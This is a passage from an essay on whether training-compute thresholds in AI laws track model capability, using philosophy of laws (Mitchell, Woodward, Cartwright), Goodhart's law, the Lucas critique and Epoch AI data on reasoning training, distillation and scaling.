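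Craver and Kaiser (2013), in *Mechanisms and Laws*, describe a stable regularity as one that holds over a large region of space and time and under a wide range of conditions. The pattern has lasted since about 2010, but that is evidence that it would hold under different conditions only to the extent that conditions changed in those years. A regularity can look more robust than it is because nothing has yet disturbed what it depends on, as spontaneous emission did before the experiments with mirrors.

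#### Strength

The strength of the regularity depends on how far apart the models are in compute. Suppose a model's capability depends only on its effective compute, which is its actual compute multiplied by a factor for the quality of the developer's methods. Suppose also that the base-10 logarithm of this factor is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, so methods typically raise or lower effective compute by a factor of about three. These figures are invented, but the shape of the result does not depend on them.

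The difference between two developers' log factors then has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. If one model used r times as much compute as another, the probability that it is more capable is Φ(log10 r / 0.71), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Ratio of compute | Chance that the larger run gives the more capable model |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 2 | 66% |
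| 1.5 | 60% |

So the regularity is strong across the whole field but weak among models of similar size, including those on either side of a legal threshold. California's act covers a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations but not one trained with 8 × 10^25. On these figures, the covered model would be more capable only three times in five.

#### Abstraction, simplicity and manageability

A count of operations is highly abstract. It is the same whether the developer trained the model on conversations, film or genetic sequences, and California's version treats integer and floating-point operations alike. Leaving out this detail is reasonable when a regulator is deciding which developers to ask for information, just as it is reasonable to ignore deuterium when studying tides. It is less reasonable when the regulator is deciding which dangers to test for. The pattern also describes populations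 of models. Mitchell notes that some relations appear only at one level of description, and a regulator cannot infer a single model's abilities from a tendency in the population.

The pattern does best on simplicity and manageability because it uses one number, which is available before training starts. Effective compute would track capability more closely, but calculating it requires an estimate of how much the methods contribute. That estimate depends on details that companies may keep secret, or on tests of the finished model, and the threshold was meant to apply before those tests.

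#### What a regulator would have to carry

With stability this low, a regulator needs to know more than the number. She needs to know which developers and years the evidence covers and what those developers had in common, including their architectures, their data and the share of compute they used after pre-training. She also needs to know how researchers counted the compute, because a count that includes generating synthetic data is not comparable with one that omits it, and how much the results vary, such as how often a model has matched a rival that used ten times as much compute. Then, for each new model, she has to check whether its developer worked in roughly the same way as the developers in the evidence.

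A statute that contains only a threshold provides none of this, so a regulator has to get it elsewhere, for instance from a periodic review like California's.

This is still much less work than testing every model. Most of the information concerns the field as a whole, so one office could collect it once a year and use it for all models, leaving only a few questions for each developer. By the limit the coin example suggested, the compute pattern is worth using as long as it saves this work. It would no longer be if methods diverged so much that the regulator had to examine each model closely to interpret its compute.

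### Does every regularity become a law?

A common complaint about the pragmatic account is that it counts too many generalizations as laws. Leuridan (2010), who defends the account in *Can Mechanisms Really Replace Laws of Nature?*, calls a generalization a pragmatic law if it describes a regularity with "some degree of stability and strength". Craver and Kaiser point out that on this definition even something that works one time in a million counts as regular, because we can state its probability as 0.000001. The claim about Goodman's coins would presumably qualify too, as a law of very low degree.

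Leuridan answers that scientists spend time and money looking for weak and local regularities because they are useful. He takes his examples from the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill. During the London cholera epidemic of 1854, John Snow found 71 deaths per 10,000 houses among customers of a company that supplied water polluted with sewage, and 5 per 10,000 among customers of a rival with clean water. More than 99% of the houses with polluted water had no deaths, so the link was weak, but the fourteenfold difference was good reason to act. Hill also noted in 1965 that arsenic causes skin cancer in people although nobody had managed to show this in any other animal, and a regularity limited to humans was enough for protecting workers.

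Snow's case supports relying on weak regularities, but it only partly carries over to compute thresholds. Suppose, to invent some figures, that 5% of the 40 models above a threshold are dangerous, and 0.2% of the 2,000 models below it. A model above the threshold is then 25 times as likely to be dangerous as one below it, yet four of the six dangerous models are below it. The regularity gives the regulator a good reason to examine the 40 models but a poor reason to ignore the others.

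A related objection is that the account gives no cut-off between laws and other generalizations. Brian Skyrms also thought that lawfulness comes in degrees, but he kept a boundary. He held that the claim about gold spheres has more "nomic force" than the claim about the coins but less than any genuine law. Mitchell declines to draw such a boundary, though she had already rejected simply stretching the word "law" to cover more cases, because that would hide the differences she wants to display. Andersen goes further in *Every View is a View From Somewhere*, a recent defense of the account. She holds that a law may apply only to certain systems in a small region of space and time, and that being less contingent does not make a law more of a law.

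If even weak, local tendencies count as laws, a legislator who learns that the compute pattern is a pragmatic law has gained almost no reason to rely on it. Her reasons have to come from how stable and strong the pattern is, compared with what the rule does to people. This limitation seems acceptable, because strict laws were never available to her for most purposes. She can set a cut-off for each use by comparing the work of checking the conditions with the work of checking the outcome, and by asking how much error the use can tolerate. The same pattern might be good enough for deciding who files a report but far too loose for banning a model.

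### Why knowing the record is not enough

Craver and Kaiser raise a harder problem for Leuridan's version of the account. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan studied heredity in fruit flies and expected his findings to hold outside the laboratory and in other species. They argue that calling the regularity he found stable only asserts that it extends to those cases. This does not explain why it extends to them or help us find where it stops holding. Morgan had grounds for his expectation because he thought other organisms had similar mechanisms of heredity.

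They recommend a method from the philosopher Daniel Steel. A researcher learns how a process works in the case she can study, then compares it with the new case at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. If the two cases are similar at a bottleneck in the process, she may be able to disregard the stages before it.

Mitchell partly answers this by insisting that a user must know the conditions under which a generalization has held. But a record of past cases doesn't show which of their shared features the generalization depends on. Most of the models in the compute record came from companies in a handful of countries, and nobody thinks the pattern depends on that. Engineers can dismiss this feature because they know roughly how compute produces capability. The same knowledge helps a regulator decide what to check in a new case, such as whether the developer used the extra compute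 to learn from good data, and how much ability the developer added after pre-training. A regulator who understands the mechanism therefore has less information to keep track of.

Leuridan argues that knowing the mechanism helps but isn't necessary, because a randomized experiment can establish a regularity without it. Randomly dividing subjects into groups balances out disturbing influences, even ones the experimenter doesn't know about. This works for drugs, but nobody can randomly assign training budgets to rival companies, so Craver and Kaiser are more convincing on compute thresholds.

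Leuridan does concede that stability and strength cannot distinguish a causal regularity from a spurious one. Craver and Kaiser give the example of a fuel gauge. A low reading predicts that the car will soon stop, but breaking the gauge would not make the car go any further. The link between compute and capability could be partly spurious too, since a rich company can both buy more chips and hire better researchers. Leuridan therefore adds Woodward's requirement that a causal regularity continue to hold when someone intervenes to change one of its variables.

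He also notes that a policy can rest on a relation that isn't causal, and he distinguishes selective policies from manipulative ones. A driver can use the fuel gauge to decide when to refuel. Similarly, a threshold that selects which developers must report to the government can work even if compute is only a sign of capability. A cap on compute, meant to keep models weak, would work only if compute contributed causally to capability. Drivers have no reason to tamper with their own fuel gauges, but a developer who wants to avoid reporting has a reason to keep its compute count below the threshold. Even a selective rule therefore needs the regularity to still hold once developers react to the rule.

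## Must the proxy still hold once developers respond to the rule?

Whether compute would still track capability once developers try to stay below a threshold depends on what kind of stability the link between them has. Stability in Mitchell's sense doesn't settle this, because it concerns how widely and how long the conditions behind a regularity actually persist. Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, agrees with her that philosophers should stop dividing generalizations into laws and accidents. But he argues that a generalization can explain something only if it has a different kind of stability, which he calls invariance.

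### Changing one variable at a time

Woodward calls a generalization invariant if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on its variables. An intervention on X with respect to Y, modeled on an idealized experiment, changes X directly and affects Y, if at all, only through that change. It must not be correlated with Y's other causes. No human has to carry it out, so a natural event can count.

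A correlation between two effects of one cause fails this test. A falling barometer often precedes a storm because a drop in air pressure produces both. The correlation holds in every country and every decade, and it would survive most changes in background conditions, even a change in the price of tea in China, to use Woodward's example. But pushing the needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm. The drop in air pressure doesn't count as an intervention on the barometer, because it affects the weather independently of the instrument.

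Woodward's own example against Mitchell is the faint radiation that fills space, which has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin in every region. This regularity is highly stable on Mitchell's scale. But if someone could warm the radiation in one region, its temperature in other regions would not change, because each region's temperature comes from conditions in the very early universe. So the temperature elsewhere doesn't explain the temperature in any one region.

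Conversely, a regularity can be invariant without being stable in Mitchell's sense. Hooke's law, F = −kX, gives the force F with which a spring pulls back when stretched a distance X, where k is a constant for that type of spring. A spring with k = 200 newtons per meter pulls back with 10 newtons at 5 centimeters and 20 newtons at 10. The relation breaks down at extreme temperatures or when the spring is stretched too far, and many other springs don't follow it at all. Springs that do follow it might exist in only one small region of the universe. But within the law's range, anyone can set the stretch and get the predicted force, and Woodward accepts that the law explains the force, though not very deeply.

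Woodward therefore describes a threshold followed by a continuum. Generalizations that hold under no interventions fall below the threshold and explain nothing. Examples are the generalizations about the background radiation and about the copper coins in Goodman's pocket, since putting a quarter in the pocket wouldn't turn the quarter into copper. Above the threshold, generalizations differ in the range of interventions they hold under, from Hooke's law near the bottom to the equations of general relativity near the top. Mitchell puts the coins and the conservation of mass-energy on a single continuum, which Woodward thinks wrongly implies that the claim about the coins explains a little.

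Waters (1998) draws a related distinction in *Causal Regularities in the Biological World of Contingent Distributions*. Some biological generalizations describe how things are distributed. For example, major arteries contain more elastin, a stretchy protein, than other vessels. Others describe causal regularities, such as that vessels rich in elastin expand when the pressure inside them rises. Waters points out that one textbook sentence often expresses both. "Large training runs produce capable models" also expresses both a causal claim, that adding compute to a given recipe makes the model more capable, and a distributional one, that capable models are currently found among the largest runs. A legal threshold relies heavily on the distribution, which developers can change by building their models differently.

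### Being sure of a regularity

Brian Skyrms, whose idea of "nomic force" also came in degrees, proposed another kind of stability, called resiliency. A proposition is resilient for someone if her degree of belief in it changes little as she learns other things. Woodward objects to treating this as a form of invariance, because invariance is a property of the world, not of anyone's beliefs.

His example is the claim that no human beings live on other planets of the solar system. Most people would go on believing it after learning almost anything else, but a colony on Mars would make it false, and nobody thinks it is a law of nature. Conversely, a newly proposed law of physics might hold under every possible intervention even though physicists have little evidence for it yet and would readily give it up.

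A regulator could have a resilient belief that compute correlates with capability. Each year's models would confirm it, and nothing she learned about the chip market or the companies would shake it. But her evidence would come from models that developers trained without a threshold to avoid. Ten more years of the same evidence would make her more confident in the pattern without showing whether it would hold once developers responded to the rule.

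### What a screening rule needs

Woodward is asking what it takes to explain something. A regulator deciding which developers must report only needs to predict which models are likely to be capable, not explain why they are. In Woodward's example of an urn full of red balls, the generalization "all the balls in this urn are red" doesn't explain any ball's color, since putting a white ball in the urn wouldn't make it red. But it is still a good basis for predicting that the next ball drawn will be red. Likewise, an astronomer who points her instrument at a new region of the sky can expect the background radiation there to be 2.7 kelvin. Mitchell's kind of stability seems to be enough for prediction.

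A regularity that holds under current conditions is not enough to support a rule if the rule gives people a reason to change those conditions. Woodward's treatment of Mendel's law helps identify the problem. The even split of genes lasts only as long as natural selection favors it, but biologists can still use the law to explain how a gene spreads, because making a gene more common or more useful to the organism doesn't by itself disturb the mechanism that produces the split. The law has to survive only the changes they are studying. The pattern behind compute thresholds depends on developers using broadly similar methods, and a threshold gives some of them a reason to use different ones.

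A screening rule needs a regularity that still predicts capability among the models developers build under the rule. This requirement is narrower than Woodward's invariance because the pattern has to survive one change, the adoption of the rule, rather than a range of experiments on compute. But it also covers developers who may change both their compute and their methods to avoid the rule. Woodward's definition of an intervention excludes this case, because an intervention on compute leaves the developer's methods unchanged.

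Invariance still helps the regulator, because if compute contributes causally to capability, a developer that trains with less compute must find a substitute or accept a weaker model.

### Monetary targets

The best-known statement that a regularity may fail when a government uses it comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who joined the Bank of England in 1968. In *Whither Now?* (1997), he recalls that the Bank asked him to find out whether the public's demand for money could be predicted from incomes and interest rates. In 1970 he and his colleagues reported fairly stable relationships for both narrow money (M1) and broad money (£M3), which included interest-bearing deposits. If that was right, the Bank could control money growth through interest rates and didn't need direct limits on bank lending. The Bank cited this work as one argument for removing the limits, and in 1971 it announced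 a new system without them.

Broad money then grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could account for, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years of being estimated. Goodhart attributes much of the failure to the new system itself, though critics blamed lax monetary policy. Banks were now free to compete and offered much higher interest on large deposits, until some borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and immediately depositing it. The relationship for M1 remained stable throughout. The regularity could fail without anyone evading a target, because the reform had changed the banking practices it depended on.

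The same thing seemed to happen abroad between 1972 and 1974, when these relationships went wrong in most developed countries. The one for the central bank's preferred measure almost always failed most clearly. Goodhart turned this into a joking footnote for a 1975 conference in Sydney, which became known as Goodhart's law. In his 1997 version, a regularity "will collapse" whenever a government seeks to rely on it for control. The better-known wording, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", appears in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a short unsigned text on a blog, written in Goodhart's first person. This milder wording fits the evidence better, and the same text calls the remark a throwaway line based on limited observation.

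The comparison between targeted and untargeted measures is stronger evidence than the slogan. The oil shock and property boom of those years could have upset any monetary relationship, so a general breakdown would prove little, but they less easily explain why the targeted measures did worst. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia research paper, describes a 1985 comparison of developed economies in which an economist named Andersen found that the targeted measure in each country behaved differently from the others.

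Some of this may be a selection effect. Central banks tended to adopt whichever measure had looked most stable so far, and its record was probably due partly to luck that wouldn't last. But losing that luck would make the chosen measure about as unreliable as the others, whereas Goodhart observed that it became less reliable than they were.

### Why good forecasts do not justify a policy

The economist Robert Lucas provided the theory missing from Goodhart's footnote in his 1976 essay *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. He criticized the large statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies. He agreed that these models forecast well over short periods and expected them to improve, but he argued that their accuracy gave no reason to trust them about the effects of a new policy.

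His best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for high inflation to go with low unemployment or high output. Suppose, with Lucas, that sellers see the price of their own product but can't tell at once whether a rise reflects demand for that product or inflation in general. They produce more when prices rise by more than they expected. In simplified form,

output above trend = a × (inflation − expected inflation)

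Suppose a = 0.5 and inflation averages 2% over a long period in which everybody expects 2%. When inflation is 4%, output is 1% above trend, and when inflation is zero, output is 1% below. A statistician will find a stable relationship in which each extra point of inflation comes with an extra half point of output. A government that trusts this relationship might decide to run inflation at 6% permanently, expecting output to stay 2% above trend. But once people expect 6%, the gain is 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0, even though the relationship held in every year of the statistician's data.

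The number a can change too. If policy makes the general price level more erratic, sellers attribute more of any price rise to inflation and respond less to it, so a falls.

Lucas argues that the numbers an economic model treats as fixed reflect decisions that many people make in light of current policy. He writes these numbers as θ(λ), where θ stands for the behavior and λ for the policy, so a change in policy changes the model used to predict its effects. He notes that new technology can change these numbers too.

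He also rejects the hope that behavior will change too slowly to matter. Some policies change it at once, as he expects a tax surcharge known to be temporary would. When behavior changes slowly, early results mislead. Statistical Phillips curves, for example, roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation of his day but missed the shift that followed. A compute threshold could likewise look successful for its first year or two, while companies finish training runs they had planned before the law passed.

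People's reactions to a policy also depend on how long they expect it to last. A standard estimate of how much an investment tax credit would increase spending on equipment assumed that firms would treat the credit as permanent. Lucas calculated that if they instead expected it to be on for about a year at a time and off for about five, the effect would be roughly 4.5 times as large, because firms would hurry to invest while the credit lasted. He thought a more realistic treatment of delays would reduce the figure somewhat. An expected end date would probably reduce efforts to avoid a compute threshold, since a developer has less reason to redesign its methods around a number that lawmakers may soon change.

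Lucas wanted governments to adopt announced rules that people understand, because only then could an outsider hope to forecast how people would respond. A threshold written into a statute meets this condition, but it also gives developers the exact figure to stay under. Forecasting their response also requires experience with similar rules. Lucas thought the American investment credit of 1962 was so new that its effects were difficult, or perhaps impossible, to assess accurately, and compute thresholds raise the same problem because they are even more recent.

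### A model of developers near the threshold

The same argument applied to compute needs only one equation:

capability = log10(compute) + log10(efficiency)

The right-hand side is the logarithm of effective compute, and efficiency includes anything that raises a model's capability without adding to its official compute count. Developers can raise efficiency in several ways, because no rule counts everything that improves a model.

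In an example with invented figures, ten developers all have an efficiency of 1 before the rule, so compute predicts capability perfectly. Nobody uses the better methods available, because they cost more in research than they save in compute. Then a legislature imposes duties on any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Suppose that avoiding the duties is worth the extra research as long as efficiency has to rise no more than sixfold. Developers who avoid the duties stop at 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, to leave room for later fine-tuning.

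| Developer | Compute before the rule (10^25 FLOP) | Compute after the rule (10^25 FLOP) | Efficiency after the rule | Capability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1 | 25.1 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1 | 25.3 |
| C | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1 | 25.5 |
| D | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1 | 25.7 |
| E | 7.9 | 7.9 | 1 | 25.9 |
| F | 13 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 26.1 |
| G | 20 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 26.3 |
| H | 32 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 26.5 |
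| I | 50 | 50 | 1 | 26.7 |
| J | 79 | 79 | 1 | 26.9 |

On the old figures, the threshold would have covered the five most capable models, F to J. Now it covers only I and J, whose developers would need gains of about eightfold and thirteenfold to get under it. The correlation between the logarithm of compute and capability falls only from 1 to 0.90 across all ten developers, but it falls from 1 to 0.22 among D to H, the five models now closest to the threshold from below. Model E has the most compute of the five but is less capable than F, G or H.

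A regulator who checked the correlation across the whole industry would therefore find little wrong. She would find even less wrong if she had data only on the models the law covers, because I and J still fit the old pattern exactly.

With efficiency held fixed, a tenfold increase in compute adds one point of capability both before and after the rule, so the equation is invariant in Woodward's sense. The regulator's shortcut of inferring capability from compute alone failed because it worked only while efficiency was the same for every developer. In Lucas's terms, efficiency belongs to the behavioral parameters θ, and the threshold is a change in the policy parameters λ.

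The outcome depends on whether developers improve their methods and whether compute contributes to capability. If F, G and H had cut their compute without improving their methods, each would have a capability of 25.8. Compute would still predict capability perfectly, and the rule would have capped those three models' capability. If compute were only a sign of wealth and talent, all five developers above the threshold could drop below it without losing capability, and the rule would then cover nobody.

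The size of the effect also depends on how burdensome the duties are. If developers would improve efficiency by at most 1.5-fold to avoid them, F, G and H would all stay above the threshold and the proxy would work as well as before. This is a reason for optimism about light reporting rules, since few companies would redesign a training run costing tens of millions of dollars to avoid filing a report. They would have a much stronger reason to redesign it if they faced an expensive audit or the risk of a delayed release. A legislature that attaches heavier duties to a threshold therefore weakens the regularity the threshold rests on.

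The legal form of the threshold also matters. The European Commission can designate models below its threshold, so F, G and H could do the extra research to stay under it and still be subject to the duties. The American states have no such power, so that research is a safer investment there.

### Telling a reaction from a trend

Goodhart's and Andersen's evidence is about banks and depositors, so it can't show whether AI developers have reacted to compute thresholds in this way. Two of the three state laws also aren't in force yet, although companies may adjust their training plans in advance.

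Rising efficiency alone would not show that developers are reacting to the rule, because they improve their methods for ordinary commercial reasons. Lucas's remark about technology applies here, since gradual progress would weaken a fixed threshold even if no company had heard of it. If developers were reacting, models should cluster just below the legal threshold, with few just above it. In the table, no developer remains between 7.9 × 10^25 and 50 × 10^25 FLOP, where there had been three.

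The European and American thresholds allow a comparison like the one between M1 and £M3. General progress in methods would affect models of every size, so it shouldn't create a gap at exactly 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Gaps at both numbers would be good evidence that developers were reacting to the rules, especially if the gaps were wider where the duties were heavier. However, the regulator would need compute figures for models on both sides of each threshold, and the law doesn't require developers below it to report.

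## Under what conditions does training compute track capability?

Developers can weaken the link between compute and capability by changing how they build models, even if they never consider the law. A regulator who relies on the link therefore needs to know which features of the building process it depends on. Nancy Cartwright's *Nomological machines and the laws they produce* offers a useful way to think about this. The philosopher argues that laws of nature, understood as regular associations between properties, are not basic. A regularity appears when parts with stable enough capacities, in a fixed enough arrangement, operate repeatedly in a stable enough environment. She calls such an arrangement a nomological machine.

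Cartwright's main illustration is Kepler's discovery that Mars travels in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. The machine consists of the sun, the planet and the gravitational pull between them. It also needs shielding, meaning that no other massive body disturbs the motion. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's account of gravity and looked for another planet. On Cartwright's reading, their description of the machine was wrong because it left out Neptune.

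Without Neptune, the sun would have had the same capacity to attract Uranus, but Uranus would have moved differently. Cartwright does not discuss AI, but the same distinction applies to compute. Extra operations may keep their capacity to improve a model even if the pattern regulators rely on, that models trained with more compute are more capable, breaks down.

Around 2023, when officials were choosing the European and American thresholds, five conditions roughly held:

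- Developers pre-trained their models with similar recipes.
- They used similar data, mostly text from the internet.
- They spent nearly all their training compute on pre-training.
- Their models learned little from other models.
- People ran the finished models in similar ways, with short answers and few tools.

Under these conditions, the model trained with more compute usually had a larger network of much the same design and had learned from more text, so compute was a reasonable guide to which of two models was more capable.

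### Compute spent after pre-training

Developers now divide their compute differently than they did when the EU drafted the AI Act. Pre-training then took 90% to 99% of it, according to a 2025 analysis by the research organization Epoch AI and staff of Google DeepMind. Around September 2024, developers found that they could get much more out of post-training, the stage that follows. In reasoning training, a post-training method, the developer rewards a model for solving problems correctly, and the model learns to work through long chains of steps before it answers.

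Epoch compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a version of o1 that had reasoning training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1-high scored 95%. Epoch estimates that the reasoning training used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training GPT-4o. With a scaling exponent of 0.1, using 10% more compute for pre-training would have cut the reducible part of the loss by only about 1%.

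These compute figures are guesses. OpenAI had not published o1's compute, and Epoch was not certain that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o. The comparison also mixes two causes, because o1-high had more training and also uses more compute for each answer. R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, is a cleaner case. It scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition when reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 steps, which took about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

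Reasoning compute grew roughly tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If a developer starts with reasoning training at 1% of pre-training compute, then increases it tenfold every four months and pre-training 4.5-fold a year, reasoning training makes up 27% of the total after eight months and 69% after a year. Josh You of Epoch expected reasoning compute to catch up with the total training compute of leading models as soon as 2026 and then slow to about fourfold growth a year, The Decoder reported. Heim and Koessler had argued for counting only pre-training compute because fine-tuning usually added about 1%, but that premise no longer holds with reasoning training.

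The changing mix would matter less if an operation of reasoning training added as much capability as an operation of pre-training. Cartwright points out that exact sciences have rules for combining capacities. A physicist who knows the gravitational and electrical forces on a particle can add them as vectors and calculate its motion. Nobody has such a rule for training compute. Epoch's analysis concludes that researchers understand poorly what each use of compute contributes, let alone how the uses interact. The EU and the states nonetheless use a rule of combination when they give every operation equal weight, and the o1 comparison suggests that this rule is wrong.

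Reasoning training may also follow regularities. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports that when models were trained by reinforcement learning on logic problems, the training effort T rose as a power of the depth of reasoning D, so that T = aD^γ. The researchers measured effort in four ways, including FLOP and processor-hours, and the curve accounted for at least 97% of the variation each time. But effort also depended on the kind of logic, with problems that used only "if... then" needing the least training and problems with "all" and "some" needing the most. Even within one training recipe, then, a regulator can infer little about what a model can do from an operation count without also knowing what the developer trained it on.

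### Models that learn from other models

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. A regulator comparing the two by training compute would have greatly underestimated the student. Meta distilled the small and mid-sized versions of Llama 4 from a larger model, Behemoth. Epoch notes that current rules typically count only the compute used to train the student, although the teacher's training largely determines what the student can learn.

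Developers also train models on text that other models have written. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took compute equal to about 25% of the pre-training budget, which Epoch calls an extreme case. Much of the text came from GPT-4o, a stronger model. The EU's count includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, but counting that still leaves out the compute used to train GPT-4o. Models now also help build training exercises. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used models to generate whole practice environments with tools, tasks and grading criteria.

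Epoch found that regulatory counts also leave out the compute used to build and run reward models, which are separate models that grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Developers may have them score millions of responses. After AI systems won gold medals at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI researchers credited a strong "universal verifier" of this kind.

In Cartwright's account, a regularity holds only while the system that produces it is shielded from outside influences. A planet keeps to its ellipse only if no heavy neighbor pulls on it, and a model's own training compute predicts its capability only if the model has not learned from another model's outputs. Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher's outputs, removes some of this shielding. If one company trains both models, a compute threshold will probably cover the teacher. If different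 companies train them, as with GPT-4o and phi-4, the student's developer can stay below the threshold.

### Tools and time to think

The same trained model can perform quite differently depending on the tools it can use. According to Epoch, OpenAI's o3 did much better with access to tools than without, although the training compute was the same. Anthropic's Claude Code makes the underlying model a far more capable programmer by connecting it to external tools and databases.

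Capability also depends on how long a model thinks about each question. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using each model's highest score across the available settings, including thinking time. This is the right way to measure what a model can do, but it means that part of the measured capability comes from compute used to run the model, which training compute doesn't include.

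### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. Earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times the training compute of the one before.

According to Epoch, reasoning techniques let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, pre-training for the same result costs $20 million and post-training still costs $2 million, so the final training run costs about a ninth as much. Epoch warns that it estimated the saving from limited data and that the saving varies by benchmark.

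OpenAI could in principle have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the post-training data, with competitors already ahead in coding. If so, GPT-5 doesn't show that compute had stopped helping. Developers used a new method on smaller models first, and for a while the better model was the one trained with less compute. Regulators relying on a compute threshold would have to deal with such a period whenever developers find a new method.

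GPT-4.5 did about as well as pre-training trends predicted. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fits a relationship between compute and benchmark scores to eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them over eight months in 2024, so methods had little time to improve between them. The article then extends the trend to GPT-4.5, which used ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, and finds that GPT-4.5 fell on or above it. But Josh You told Transformer, for *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

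Both reports can be true. The extra compute improved GPT-4.5 about as much as would be expected from the Llama models, while a competitor with a different training recipe achieved greater capability with less compute.

Epoch AI estimates that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs were growing fivefold a year, a rate that would have multiplied compute by more than 50 over that period. Capability still grew faster than before. Epoch found that the best score on its capabilities index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, and that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. In a later comparison by Epoch, the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

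Epoch distinguishes efficiency gains in pre-training from changes in what a law's count of operations measures. If efficiency gains were the only change, a legislature could update the threshold in its law from time to time, but a new threshold does not help if the count no longer measures the same thing.

### What scaling laws can predict

For a fixed training recipe, the relationship between compute and loss is among the most regular in deep learning. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) compares scaling laws to the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Hooke, which scientists discovered empirically and explained later. According to the paper, nobody yet knows why loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent, and no framework can reliably predict exponents in realistic settings.

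Most proposed explanations start from the structure of the data. A simplified version runs as follows. Suppose that language contains a vast number of patterns, and that the k-th most common one contributes an amount proportional to k^-(1+a) to the loss of a model that has not learned it. A model that has learned the n most common patterns is left with the loss from all the others:

sum over k > n of k^-(1+a) ≈ n^-a / a

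If the number of patterns learned grows in proportion to compute, C, the loss falls as C^-a. The exponent a then depends on how quickly the patterns in the data become rarer, so developers who train on similar text will find similar exponents. A developer who filters the text or replaces it with synthetic data may find a different exponent. Simon and colleagues say the exponent may also depend on the architecture and on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters.

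How much extra compute reduces loss depends heavily on the scaling exponent. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, cite early measurements on vision, language and audio tasks in which the exponent ranged from −0.07 to −0.35. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by 15% with an exponent of −0.07 and by 55% with an exponent of −0.35.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin separate two claims about scaling. The weak claim, that loss falls with compute as a power law, would be false if the curve flattened. The strong claim is that new abilities emerge as the loss falls. They argue that no observation could refute the strong claim, because its proponents do not predict which abilities will appear or when. The strong claim is closer to what a legislator cares about, but she would do better to replace it with a specific, testable one, such as that no model trained with less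 than 10^25 FLOP passes a certain test of virology skills.

#### From loss to test scores

Research on predicting test scores gives mixed results. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites Krajewski and colleagues (2025), who found that accuracy on downstream tasks followed simple power laws in compute under controlled conditions. It also cites several studies, including Lourie and colleagues (2025), that found such predictions much noisier and less reliable than predictions of loss.

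Their own study comes closest to directly testing the compute-capability regularity. They collected scores on six benchmarks for about 5,000 existing versions of language models and tested about 2,000 more, released between 2022 and 2026. For each level of pre-training compute, they estimated a boundary that 98% of models should fall below, rather than an average score. At 10^24 FLOP the boundary was 83% for following instructions, 54% for the hardest MATH problems and 42% for GPQA.

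To test whether the boundary lasts, they fitted it to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. For four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of 98%. New models exceeded it much more often in mathematics, and somewhat more often in instruction-following. Each test covered only about the next three months, and the last ended in March 2025. In a further sample of about 2,400 open models released up to March 2026, the old boundary was still above the best scores for most tasks, with mathematics again the main exception.

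Using compute improved the predictions modestly. A boundary that set one ceiling for all models, regardless of compute, had an average calibration error of 3.6% on later models, compared with 2.2% for the boundary that used compute. On the measure that Zhang and colleagues used to fit the curves, compute reduced the prediction error by about a fifth.

An upper boundary suits a screening rule better than an average does, because a regulator who worries about missing dangerous models needs to know how capable a model below the threshold could be. The results are fairly reassuring for factual knowledge but not for mathematics. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable score of a 13-billion-parameter model on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% to 94% over the period of their data. On MMLU-Pro, a test of professional knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept their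 lead.

In 2025 Sara Hooker, a critic of compute thresholds, argued that bigger models are no longer reliably better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this depends on the task. They did not test dangerous abilities, so it remains unclear whether skill at breaking into computer networks, for example, varies with model size more as mathematical skill does or more as factual knowledge does.

### Comparing models of the same date

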